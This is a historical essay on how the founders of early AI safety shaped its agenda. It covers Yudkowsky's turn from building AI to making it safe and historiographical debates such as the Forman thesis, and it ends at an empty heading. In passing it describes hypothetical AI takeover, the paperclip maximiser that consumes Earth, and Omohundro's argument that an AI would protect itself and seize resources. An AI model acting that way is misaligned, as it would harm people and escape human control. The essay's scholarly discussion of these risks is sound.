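# How the founders' temperaments and backgrounds shaped the research agenda of early AI safety

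## The people and institutions of early AI safety

Early AI safety was the work of a small number of people, between about 1996 and 2016, on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. Much of it took place outside universities, on mailing lists and blogs and at a small American non-profit, the Singularity Institute. By 2016 the subject had a bestselling book, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and a large philanthropic funder. It also had a research agenda, meaning a set of problems, an order of priority among them and a customary way of stating each one. Researchers put unusual emphasis on two problems: how to give a machine goals that match human values, and how an ideal agent should make decisions. Participants still disagree about whether the subject required that emphasis or whether it came from the particular people who arrived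 first.

### Precursors

The worry is much older than the field. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a machine that plays a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including its survival. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) credits the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better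 machine, which could design a better one still. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1970 Good called for an association to discuss safeguards, but no organisation devoted to the safety of such machines appeared for another thirty years. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, brought the argument to a wide readership in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, and named human extinction as one possible result.

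### From mailing lists to laboratories

Several of the people who turned this worry into a field wrote to the same mailing list in the 1990s. It belonged to the Extropians, a group of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities), and it started in 1991. Four of its members matter most here:

- **Eliezer Yudkowsky** (born 1979) is a self-taught American writer with no university education. He began by wanting to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI and turned to making it safe around 2000.
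- **Nick Bostrom** (born 1973) is a Swedish philosopher who also studied logic, physics and computational neuroscience. He made "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss, into an academic subject.
- **Robin Hanson** (born 1959) is an economist who had earlier worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA. He expects machine intelligence to grow more gradually than Yudkowsky does.
- **Wei Dai** worked in applied cryptography and wrote about decision theory in his own time. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* has him posting to the Cypherpunks list from 1994, the Extropians list from 1997, SL4 from 2002 and LessWrong from 2009.

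In 2000, Yudkowsky launched SL4, a mailing list for discussing superhuman AI and similar prospects. On 27 July that year, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the Institute's stated purpose until 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The field's first organisation therefore meant to build such an AI itself, with safety as a design requirement. It later shifted its emphasis to reducing the risk from AI that others might build. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

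Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes an early programme concerned mostly with the ethics of human enhancement, alongside work on catastrophic risks and on the possibility of copying a brain into a computer. Bostrom and his colleagues gave more time to AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning improved. Bostrom was then writing a book about catastrophic risks, but the chapter on AI grew until it displaced the rest, and the book became *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute closed in April 2024.

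Meanwhile the discussion had moved to blogs. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily on reasoning, ethics and AI. LessWrong, a group blog that grew out of his posts, opened in 2009 and soon became the main place for public argument about AI safety. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias how suddenly an AI could improve itself, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Its notes on contributors give some idea of the two men's different standing. They list Hanson as an associate professor at George Mason University, while MIRI, which employed Yudkowsky, describes him as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI.

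DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Demis Hassabis, one of its three founders, was a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and he became its chief executive. Another founder, Shane Legg, was a computer scientist from New Zealand who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took its dangers seriously before the company existed.

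The subject became respectable, quite quickly, in 2014 and 2015. *Superintelligence* won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit then less than a year old, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together at a conference in Puerto Rico. In December a group that included Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a laboratory with the declared aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Four more people came to prominence in these years, from rather different directions:

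- **Stuart Russell**, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.
- **Paul Christiano**, a theoretical computer scientist, had written on LessWrong since 2010. As Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* (2026), he was doing substantial safety research by 2013, and later argued for working on the kind of AI that existing methods seemed likely to produce.
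- **Dario Amodei** was lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), a paper that stated safety problems in the terms of ordinary machine learning. He worked at OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic.
- **Holden Karnofsky** co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. He then led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016.

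### Who counts as a founder

Richard Ngo wrote that retrospective. The podcast Manifold introduces him as an independent researcher who used to work on OpenAI's governance team. He names eleven founders, by which he means the people who set up the early institutions of AI safety and developed its early ideas, before about 2015. Six are Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Wei Dai, Legg and Karnofsky. The other five are Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute until 2011; Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, both researchers there; Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was widely read among the same people; and Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage Research, a small organisation that studied psychology and social change.

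Ngo identifies three waves after the founders. The "old guard" joined or supported the founders before about 2015, and includes Christiano and Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. The "safety scalers", among whom Ngo counts himself, arrived between then and about 2020, as the field was becoming a profession. The "newcomers" have arrived since.

Ngo warns that all this rests on intuition and gossip, and his warning should be taken at face value. He also drew up the list while arguing that the field's earliest members are still disproportionately its best thinkers, which gave him some reason to remember the impressive ones. His dates are loose as well. His March 2025 talk, *How to change a changing world*, divides the joint history of AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) into three waves. The first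 runs from 2005 to 2013, so it starts five years after the Singularity Institute was founded.

The omissions from Ngo's list are a bigger problem. It leaves out Russell, who did more than almost anyone to make the subject acceptable to computer scientists, and Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" argued that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. It includes Legg but not his co-founder, Hassabis. It also omits Atkins and Stoeckel, two of the three founders of the earliest institution. In practice, Ngo seems to have listed the people whose ideas he considers formative.

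It is reasonable to count people as founders because they shaped the agenda, but this makes the founders' influence true by definition and so makes it harder to judge how far they shaped it. The list also leans towards one circle. At least seven of the eleven worked for the Singularity Institute or wrote regularly on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, so an interest in decision theory will look typical of founders when it may only be typical of people who wrote on one website. A list headed by Russell, Omohundro and Hassabis would put the origins of the field much closer to mainstream AI research. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* took the central examples of founders to be those who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, which would move the field's beginning to 2010 at the earliest and leave out Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

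It is safer to count as a founder anyone who did sustained work on the safety of highly capable AI before 2016, whatever problems they thought were important. The comparison then includes Russell, Omohundro and Amodei as well as Yudkowsky and Wei Dai.

### The problems they chose

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for people as it improves itself. Self-improvement makes this difficult because a machine that rewrites its own program might also change its goals.

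Value specification is the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want, including what they failed to state. Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is a machine told to make paperclips that converts the whole Earth into paperclips and the means of making them. Limiting the number does not obviously help. Burden et al. explain that a machine told to make exactly one million and then stop can never be quite certain it counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep using resources to recount them.

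Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes, while one following evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for. The two theories can lead to different choices when a program must decide whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself and neither can observe the other before choosing. The program's choice does not cause the copy's choice, but it is excellent evidence of it. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), the program should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

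Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on idealised agents, including decision theory and how an agent can reason reliably about itself. Commenters on an earlier part of Ngo's retrospective, *What just happened?*, mention two typical topics: how programs can cooperate by proving theorems about each other, and how far a formal system can define truth for its own statements. The work was deliberately abstract. In 2015, the year he became MIRI's director, Nate Soares described it as a search for the problems that would remain unsolved even if the task were far easier.

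This choice was partly typical of its time. Burden et al. point out that AI researchers generally had come to model their systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, and that most safety work before 2014 was theoretical. Nobody had a highly capable system to run experiments on. That explains why the early work was theoretical, but not why it focused on these problems rather than others. In 2005 academics held a symposium on machine ethics, the study of how to make fairly limited machines behave morally, but they had little contact with the people on SL4. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk from AI in a 2004 book about catastrophes, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and worried that machines would become self-aware and revise their own goals. Hanson wanted to apply the economics of growth. When Amodei and his co-authors made their own list of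 problems in 2016, it included harmful side effects, safe exploration and the behaviour of a trained system in conditions unlike those of its training. Several of these approaches included value specification or something close to it, but none included the rivalry between causal and evidential decision theory, which for some years was near the top of the agenda at the one institute devoted entirely to AI safety.

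## Explaining a research agenda by its reasons or by its founders

Historians of science call an explanation internalist if it appeals to arguments, evidence and results, and externalist if it appeals to personality, training, networks, money or culture. An internalist explanation of why the Singularity Institute ranked decision theory so high is that a program may have to deal with copies of itself, the usual rules for making decisions go wrong in such cases, and so somebody needed to find a better rule. An externalist explanation would describe the people who set the agenda, what they had studied and whom they talked to.

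The terms "internalism" and "externalism" come from a long dispute about physics. *Between understanding and control* (Del Santo, 2023) dates externalism to the early 1930s, when historians began to abandon the view of science as a steady accumulation of truths. Boris Hessen, a Soviet physicist, explained Isaac Newton's work by the economic and technical needs of Newton's time. Ludwik Fleck then described scientific progress as agreement within "thought collectives", and Robert Merton developed Hessen's approach into the sociology of science. *Beyond Internalism and Externalism* (Schuster, 2020) defines an internalist as someone who assumes that the history of science is the history of its inner intellectual logic.

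### What counts as a reason

The boundary between internal and external history is harder to draw than these definitions suggest, because it depends on which theory of scientific rationality one uses. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, Lakatos (1970) assigned a step to internal history if it could be shown to be reasonable under such a theory, and left the rest to psychology and sociology. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, gives Lakatos's example of inductivism, roughly the view that scientists should accept only hard facts and safe generalisations from them. An inductivist can explain why Johannes Kepler concluded from Tycho Brahe's precise observations that the planets move in ellipses. But an inductivist can't explain why scientists select some facts and ignore others, and must leave that to external history. A research agenda consists mostly of choices about what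 to study, and a theory of rationality that can't explain those choices will make them all look like matters of personality.

Lakatos thought that a sweeping external explanation was usually a sign of a weak theory of rationality, and that a better theory could let internal history explain more. His warning applies to anyone who finds it odd to worry about exact copies of computer programs and immediately explains the worry by the character of the people who had it.

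It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a decision afterwards with reasons that should have been behind it but weren't. Lakatos did this himself when writing about William Prout, a chemist who believed that every atomic weight was a multiple of hydrogen's. Lakatos wrote that Prout knew the atomic weight of chlorine was 35.5 and kept to his theory anyway, but admitted in a footnote that Prout thought the figure was 36. Founders and their admirers can make the same mistake when they explain past decisions.

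Nanay (2017), in *Internal History versus External History*, argues that historians need both sorts of history. His example is the "modern synthesis" in evolutionary biology. An internal history describes how Darwin's theory of natural selection was compatible with population genetics and how the two combined. An external history describes the biologists, what influenced them and how they dealt with one another. If a scientist accepts a theory that implies a further claim, the implication is by far the easiest explanation of why she accepts that claim. But historians can observe only what people wrote and did, and an internal history that ignored those writings and actions would have no evidence.

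David Bloor, a sociologist of science, wanted to use the same style of explanation for all beliefs. His book *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) included a symmetry principle, which *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes: "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". A historian who follows it cannot explain the beliefs of a dispute's winners by their evidence and those of the losers by their upbringing. If Yudkowsky's background explains why he worked on decision theory, the historian must also explain why most academic computer scientists did not. Critics object that if the same causes could explain any belief, they cannot explain why a person held a particular one. But Bloor allowed that other causes work alongside social ones. A historian can look for causes on both sides of a dispute and count a good argument among them.

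Shapin (1992) reviewed the whole debate in *Discipline and Bounding*, which Nanay recommends as a summary of the many senses in which historians had used the two terms. According to Martini, in *La relación Merton-Shapin a partir del debate historiográfico internismo/externismo*, Shapin tries in his own work to break down the dichotomies the dispute had created. The labels are still useful for kinds of explanation, but the same event can fit both. For example, a teacher who shows a student a valid argument influences the student and also gives the student a reason.

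### Physicists and causality in Weimar Germany

The best-known attempt to explain the content of a hard science by its surroundings concerns quantum mechanics. In *Weimar Culture, Causality, and Quantum Theory, 1918–1927* (1971), the American historian Paul Forman argued that German physicists became willing to give up causality because the educated German public had come to hate it. Causality here means determinism, the principle that the present state of the world fixes what happens next.

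Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler summarise the argument in *The Forman Thesis* (2011). Germany had lost a war and an empire. Fashionable books, above all Oswald Spengler's *Decline of the West*, turned readers against rationality and materialism and in favour of intuition, and critics singled out causality as too mechanical. Physicists had to face this public in person, because German professors customarily gave speeches to colleagues from every faculty. Forman read the speeches and found prominent physicists and mathematicians offering to abandon or restrict causality before quantum mechanics appeared in 1925, so the new theory could not have persuaded them. His chapter headings list the Viennese physicist Franz Exner and the mathematician Hermann Weyl as the earliest converts, from 1919, followed by Richard von Mises, Walter Schottky and Walther Nernst in the summer and autumn of 1921,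 and later Erwin Schrödinger. In *The Reception of the Forman Thesis in Modernity and Postmodernity* (2022), Forman restated his claim that the mood after the war made physicists want a quantum mechanics without causality, look for one and gladly accept it when it came.

Comparisons between countries support Forman. Kojevnikov (2022), in *Revisiting the Forman Thesis*, reports Forman's later finding that British physicists, who met less hostility to science, were less committed to acausality. Forman also found that American physicists were largely indifferent to the question. Kojevnikov adds the Soviet Union, where official Marxist philosophy treated causality as beyond question. Abram Joffe, the leading manager of Soviet physics, told a Marxist audience that quantum mechanics was statistical but causal, and that particles lost their individuality in it, which suited a collectivist state.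 In Germany, physicists presented the same theory as acausal and as proof that particles had an "indestructible individuality".

Few historians published rebuttals. John Hendry, whose reply Kojevnikov quotes at length, conceded that physicists knew of the public's hostility to causality and that it influenced their attitudes. But he thought Forman had neglected strong reasons within physics for doubting determinism, and that some of the supposed conversions did not hold up under scrutiny. Critics also pointed to Albert Einstein and Max Planck, who lived in the same Germany and never adapted. Kojevnikov answers that Forman had discussed these men himself and needed them for his argument. Their resistance does not rule out a strong influence on other physicists.

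Individual careers fit neither account very well. Schrödinger championed acausality in 1922 but had lost his enthusiasm for it by August 1926. In the meantime he had produced a wave theory of the atom that appealed to physicists because they could picture it. Wolfgang Pauli moved in the other direction. In 1925 he wanted to keep probability out of the fundamental laws, but a year later, after contributing to the statistical reading of Schrödinger's theory, he became a permanent defender of that reading. German culture had not changed much in those months, but both men had new results of their own to promote.

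The dates cause more trouble for Forman's argument. Exner, supposedly a convert of 1919, had said much the same thing in 1907, before Germany lost the First World War. *"Philosophysics" at the University of Vienna* (2021) quotes his inaugural speech as rector of the university, in which he described everything in nature as the result of random events, and laws as regularities that emerge from enormous numbers of them. Stöltzner (2003), in *Causality, realism and the two strands of Boltzmann's legacy*, traces a debate between Vienna and Berlin about Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical physics that began long before quantum mechanics. The Viennese had learned a weak notion of causality from the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, and could accept that even the most basic laws were statistical. Planck, in Berlin, started from Kant's philosophy and insisted that strict laws must underlie the probabilities.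 Stöltzner counts von Mises and Schrödinger among the Viennese as well, so at least three of the converts in Forman's chapter headings came from a tradition older than the Weimar Republic.

This is a serious objection to Forman, but it does not support internalism, because the explanation is still the physicists' background, though a different part of it. Physicists in two cities knew the same results from Boltzmann but interpreted them differently, apparently because they had absorbed different philosophies. The internalist reply has also weakened since 1971, when most physicists considered acausality part of quantum mechanics itself. Largely because of David Bohm and John Bell, physicists now recognise that causal interpretations are possible. If the equations permit both causal and acausal interpretations, they cannot be the whole reason German physicists settled on acausality.

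A moderate version of Forman's thesis holds up. The surrounding culture made some physicists more willing to give up determinism and affected how they described their theory, while problems in atomic physics gave them independent reasons to doubt determinism. Forman saw little connection between the theory and the philosophy that physicists attached to it. The historian Norton Wise preferred to treat culture as a set of resources that physicists drew on, which leaves them more choice than Forman's account, in which they capitulated to it.

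### Noticing, concluding and ranking

Much of this dispute conflates separate questions. A founder's background might explain who noticed a problem, what they concluded about it, or how much priority they gave it. Planck and Exner both noticed that statistical physics raised a question about determinism, but they answered it differently. American physicists also knew about the question but gave it low priority. Their indifference is evidence that surroundings affect priorities, but not that Americans would have reached a different answer if pressed for one.

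The same holds for AI safety. Hanson and Yudkowsky belonged to the same mailing list and wrote for the same blog. That may help explain how both came to think about superhuman machines, but it cannot explain why they disagreed about how fast such machines would improve. Posner seems to have noticed a danger from AI on his own, but he never made it his life's work.

If any competent person who thought about copied programs would discover the puzzle about cooperating with a copy, then noticing it did not depend on the founders, but a different group still might not have spent years on it. Evidence that a founder ranked the puzzle high because he enjoyed mathematics would not count against his solution, which other people might have reached with less enthusiasm.

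Ranking is the hardest of these to explain by reasons alone, because it depends on how much time people think they have, what others are already doing and what they themselves are good at. A mathematician who picks a mathematical problem may be following her tastes, or she may be sensibly choosing the work she does best. In the second case, her training is both an external cause of the choice and one of her reasons for it.

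### Imprinting and intellectual movements

In a 1965 essay on social structure and organisations, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave a general reason why origins might matter long afterwards. He observed that organisations of a given type tend to appear in bursts and to take a form that suits the technology and society of the time. Many keep that form for decades, whether because it still works well, because people have acquired interests and beliefs that protect it, or because no competitor is good enough to force a change. Later sociologists called this process imprinting.

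Stinchcombe was mainly interested in the period in which an organisation began. A founder effect is narrower, a lasting feature that a group gets from the few people who happened to start it. One could tell the two apart by comparing organisations of the same age with different founders. It is reasonable to look for imprinting in a small institute that depends on sympathetic donors, since it faces little of the competition that might force a change. But the theory explains only why a feature lasts. The founders may have had excellent reasons for it, and it may have lasted because those reasons were good.

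Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a theory in 2005 of scientific and intellectual movements, which they defined as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other intellectuals. They expected movements to arise when people of high standing are unhappy with the dominant ideas in their field. In their theory, a movement's success then depends on access to jobs, money and prestige, on places where recruits can meet, and on presenting its ideas in a way that appeals to the people it hopes to win over.

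Early AI safety fits this theory only in part. Yudkowsky had no standing in academic AI when he co-founded the Singularity Institute, although the mailing lists gave recruits somewhere to meet. The theory fits 2014 and 2015 better, when Bostrom and Russell lent their reputations to the subject. It explains more about why an agenda spreads than about who thought of it.

### Four tests

Explanations from temperament are cheap, because almost anybody's life contains something that resembles their work. Four comparisons make such explanations easier to refute.

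The simplest test is the order of events. If a founder held a view before joining a group, the group did not give it to him. Establishing the order requires dated documents. In the early 1960s Thomas Kuhn and his colleagues interviewed about a hundred physicists for a history of quantum theory. Kojevnikov writes that the physicists' memories had adapted to later rationalisations and often contradicted the letters and manuscripts of the time. For the same reason, old mailing-list posts are better evidence about early AI safety than recent memoirs. But an early date rules out only one influence. Exner's speech, for example, rules out Weimar culture as the source of his view, but Vienna remains a possible source.

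Another approach is to compare people who shared a background. Einstein and Planck lived in Weimar Germany and remained determinists, so living there was not enough to make a physicist abandon determinism. It may still have influenced physicists, just as smoking is harmful even though some smokers stay healthy. A better test is to compare how common a view was among people with the background and among people without it.

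Another approach is to look for people from different backgrounds who reached the same conclusion. *Parallel Convergences* (Giovanelli, 2025) describes how the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who came from the Kantian tradition, had by 1936 arrived at major tenets of the Viennese view, including the idea that statistical laws are fundamental. A Viennese training was therefore not necessary for holding that idea. But quantum mechanics was about ten years old by then, so Cassirer's agreement is little evidence of who would have reached the idea without quantum mechanics.

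Independent discovery is the strongest of the four tests when it can be established. Merton argued in the early 1960s that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people working separately, and that many discoveries with a single known discoverer would have been made by someone else if the first had not published. On this view, an individual founder mostly affects when a discovery is made. Kuhn had already raised a difficulty in a 1959 essay on the conservation of energy. The dozen or so men whom historians credited with discovering it had not all said the same thing, and their work looked like one discovery mainly in hindsight. Anyone who applies the test to AI safety has to check that two people found the same problem and did not merely use similar words.

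When two groups find the same problem, the evidence that the subject led them to it is stronger if they worked independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on one view studying the subject tends to lead people to a certain problem, so any group finds it with probability 0.6. On the rival view, finding the problem depends on having a particular kind of founder, and any group finds it with probability 0.1. The probability that two independent groups both find it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on the first view and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on the second, so the evidence favours the first view by 36 to 1. If the second group learned of the problem from the first, and would have taken it up on either view, only the first group's discovery counts as evidence, and the ratio falls to 0.6 to 0.1, or 6 to 1.

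| What happened | Probability if the subject forces the problem | Probability if it depends on the founder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups found it independently | 0.36 | 0.01 | 36 to 1 |
| The second group learned of it from the first | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 to 1 |
| There is an even chance that the second group learned of it from the first | 0.48 | 0.055 | about 9 to 1 |
| Two groups found it independently and three others looked without finding it | 0.023 | 0.007 | about 3 to 1 |

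Even a suspicion of contact lowers the ratio considerably. With an even chance that the second group learned from the first, it is about 9 to 1, much closer to 6 than to 36. Groups that never met may also have read the same essay, and Vinge's was widely available from 1993. The last row concerns a different error, which is to count the people who found a problem and forget those who looked but did not find it, who are easy to overlook because they leave nothing to cite.

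The ratios measure how far the evidence should shift an opinion, and where a person ends up also depends on where they began. Someone who initially thought the founder explanation ten times more likely should favour the subject explanation by 3.6 to 1 after two groups independently found the problem. If the second group had learned from the first, the same person should still favour the founder explanation, by 10 to 6. The calculation covers only whether a group notices a problem. Estimating how high the group would rank it would require quite different numbers.

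### Origins and truth

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, but chemists accept the structure because it fits the behaviour of benzene. Even if Spengler's readers helped push physicists towards indeterminism, that does not make atoms any more deterministic. Accepting a research agenda because brilliant people started it would be equally mistaken.

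The origins of a belief matter when people treat the fact that someone holds it as evidence. Someone who cannot follow the mathematics of decision theory may reasonably give some weight to a capable researcher's view that the subject is urgent. But if the researcher's tastes would have led him to that view even if the subject were not urgent, his testimony is worth little, though his arguments are just as good. Agreement can lose value for the same reason as the second find in the invented example. Twenty people who worked something out separately are much better evidence than twenty who learned it from one blog. The same scrutiny applies to sceptics, since a professor who dismissed AI safety in 2005 because colleagues would have laughed was not giving evidence against it.

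The physicist Bell made proper use of the history of a belief. He was already challenging the orthodox, acausal interpretation of quantum mechanics in the 1960s, before Forman's study appeared. Kojevnikov writes that Bell knew of the study and took further encouragement from it. Bell's case against the orthodox interpretation still rested on physics.

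## Temperament and Yudkowsky's turn from building AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky's temperament is the easiest of the founders' to study, because he wrote about it at length and many of his early posts survive with their dates. Temperament here means a person's lasting dispositions, as far as we can tell from what they said about themselves and what they did. In the autumn of 2008, soon after he turned 29, Yudkowsky published a series of autobiographical essays on Overcoming Bias about how he came to devote himself to building a superhuman AI and later realised that his original plan would have killed everyone.

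### The account he gave in 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that when he questioned his family's Judaism as a boy, his parents answered that logic has limits and that he would see the religion's truth when he had more experience. He raised the subject once at school, with no better result, and gave up. By eleven he was nearly an atheist. He concluded that adults who ranked experience above intelligence did not understand intelligence. He also came to see differences in intelligence as the worst unfairness among people, one that technology could correct for everybody.

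At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out* by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, a response to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. According to *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he grew up seeing a conflict between scientists and engineers and the frightened people who wanted to regulate them.

In 1996 Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion and immediately decided to spend his life creating one. Until then he had intended to work on nanotechnology, building machines and materials molecule by molecule. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question for his parents' cliché again and dismissed it. He had used his intelligence to build his own ethics, so he assumed that a much greater intelligence would have much better ethics.

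By 1997 Yudkowsky wanted an inescapable argument for building superintelligence, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that case does not affect the choice. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to discover it and should build something clever enough to find it. To illustrate with invented numbers, let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and suppose that if it does, building a superintelligence is worth 100 and not building one is worth 0. The advantage of building is then p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0, which is 90 if p is 0.9 and 10 if p is 0.1. It is positive for any p above zero, so anyone who accepts the premises does not need to estimate p.

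Yudkowsky later realized he had assumed that any reasoning able to compel every possible mind would be what people mean by "right".

His doubts began in 2000 when, as he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. The flaw looked small, and he could reply that if nothing is right, respecting their preference isn't right either. But people with that preference would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival, and he could not bear the thought of factions fighting over the intelligence explosion. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer not to be killed. So he began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality.

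If such preferences count, the 1997 argument can no longer assign a value of zero to the case where life has no meaning. Suppose people's survival is worth 50 even if life has no meaning, and the machine would kill them in that case. The advantage of building is then p × 100 − (1 − p) × 50. This is 85 at p = 0.9 but −35 at p = 0.1, so whether building is better depends on the probability.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that Friendly AI was at first a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to have no meaning. Having a fallback made it easier for him to admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, but he still meant to start programming an AI as soon as the Institute had enough money.

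According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), the decisive idea came from a science fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write. He had already contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. The story needed a physical effect that forced a certain outcome by constraining the events leading up to it, without any thinking. Comparing all three led him to the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. Such a process doesn't need wisdom and could aim at any outcome. He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

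He dated this realisation to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described deciding to stop and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe to do so.

### Checking the memoir

Yudkowsky wrote these essays largely from memory and acknowledged that his memory might be wrong. He could not stand to read his old writing, people who had been present had already corrected him once, and he was unsure of the order of events and the years. He also drew lessons from each episode, several of them aimed at AI researchers who he thought were repeating his mistakes, so he would tend to remember whatever illustrated those lessons.

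Contemporary documents nevertheless confirm the outline. In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his web page "Staring Into The Singularity", which offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The announcement is better evidence than the page, because the oldest version of the page that a reader of *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find was a revision from 2000. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's role is to become or create its successors. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before anyone could destroy the world with nanotechnology. This fits his recollection that a debate in 1997 or 1998 convinced him nanotechnology could cause human extinction, and that he used the danger as a new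 reason for his existing plan. In *Re: Major Technologies*, written in January 1999, he was already predicting that someone would reduce the Earth to "grey goo".

The dates of his reversal also fit the Institute's work. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the launch of Flare, a programming language intended as a step towards building an AI, to July 2001 and its cancellation to 2003.

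Other documents match the memoir less closely. Yudkowsky remembered that in 1996 he would have been reluctant to define intelligence at all and would have refused outright to define it mathematically. But in *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) told a correspondent that he had "a technical definition" of smartness, in terms of what a mind finds obvious, can invent and can comprehend. This definition was not mathematical, so it contradicts only his recollection that he would have been reluctant to give any definition.

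He also misremembered, or at least simplified, why he gave up his plan for an open-source AI project. The memoir presents this as the one change of strategy that followed from his new concern about safety. His explanation at the time was more optimistic. In a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he attributed the changes largely to a better understanding of self-improving AI, which might allow a small private team to build one with fewer resources than he had expected. Timelines records that he marked large parts of the plan obsolete in September 2000.

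The biggest discrepancy concerns extinction. In the memoir, Yudkowsky is mildly surprised in 2000 by the thought that people might object to an AI killing them. But in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) had already written that although superintelligences would be ethical, this might not stop them "taking us apart for spare atoms". He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater. He added that his dedication to the singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0% and 90%, almost exactly the conclusion of the 1997 argument. So in 2000 he already knew that everyone might die, and the new idea was that other people's objections to dying could count against his plan. In 2002 he also realised that humanity might die without giving birth to anything greater.

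The memoir is also unfair to whoever raised the original objection. In the 2008 version, an unnamed person tells Yudkowsky that being good is a matter of wisdom and calls him "young prodigy". Bostrom had raised the objection without condescension in December 1998, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked and said he saw no threshold of intelligence beyond which wickedness becomes impossible. Yudkowsky may have had somebody else in mind in 2008, but he had met a good version of the argument about four years before he fully accepted its conclusion. Bostrom (1998) went on to defend building values into the machine, a proposal that Yudkowsky had just called "exactly the wrong answer".

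Nobody can check the parts of the memoir that matter most to an explanation from temperament. Yudkowsky's quarrels with his parents left no record, and in 2008 he would not show anyone the unfinished story. Before he wrote the essays, he did tell the SL4 list that he suspected he would not have been so wrong about superintelligence if his parents and others had not kept repeating that intelligence has nothing to do with morality (Yudkowsky, 2004). He evidently did not make up this explanation for the essays, but he first gave it two years after changing his mind, when he had good reason to look for one. The optimization idea is a little easier to trace. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at, he said that "optimization process" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". This shows that the phrase was in use by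 May 2004, but not what inspired it.

### The argument from temperament

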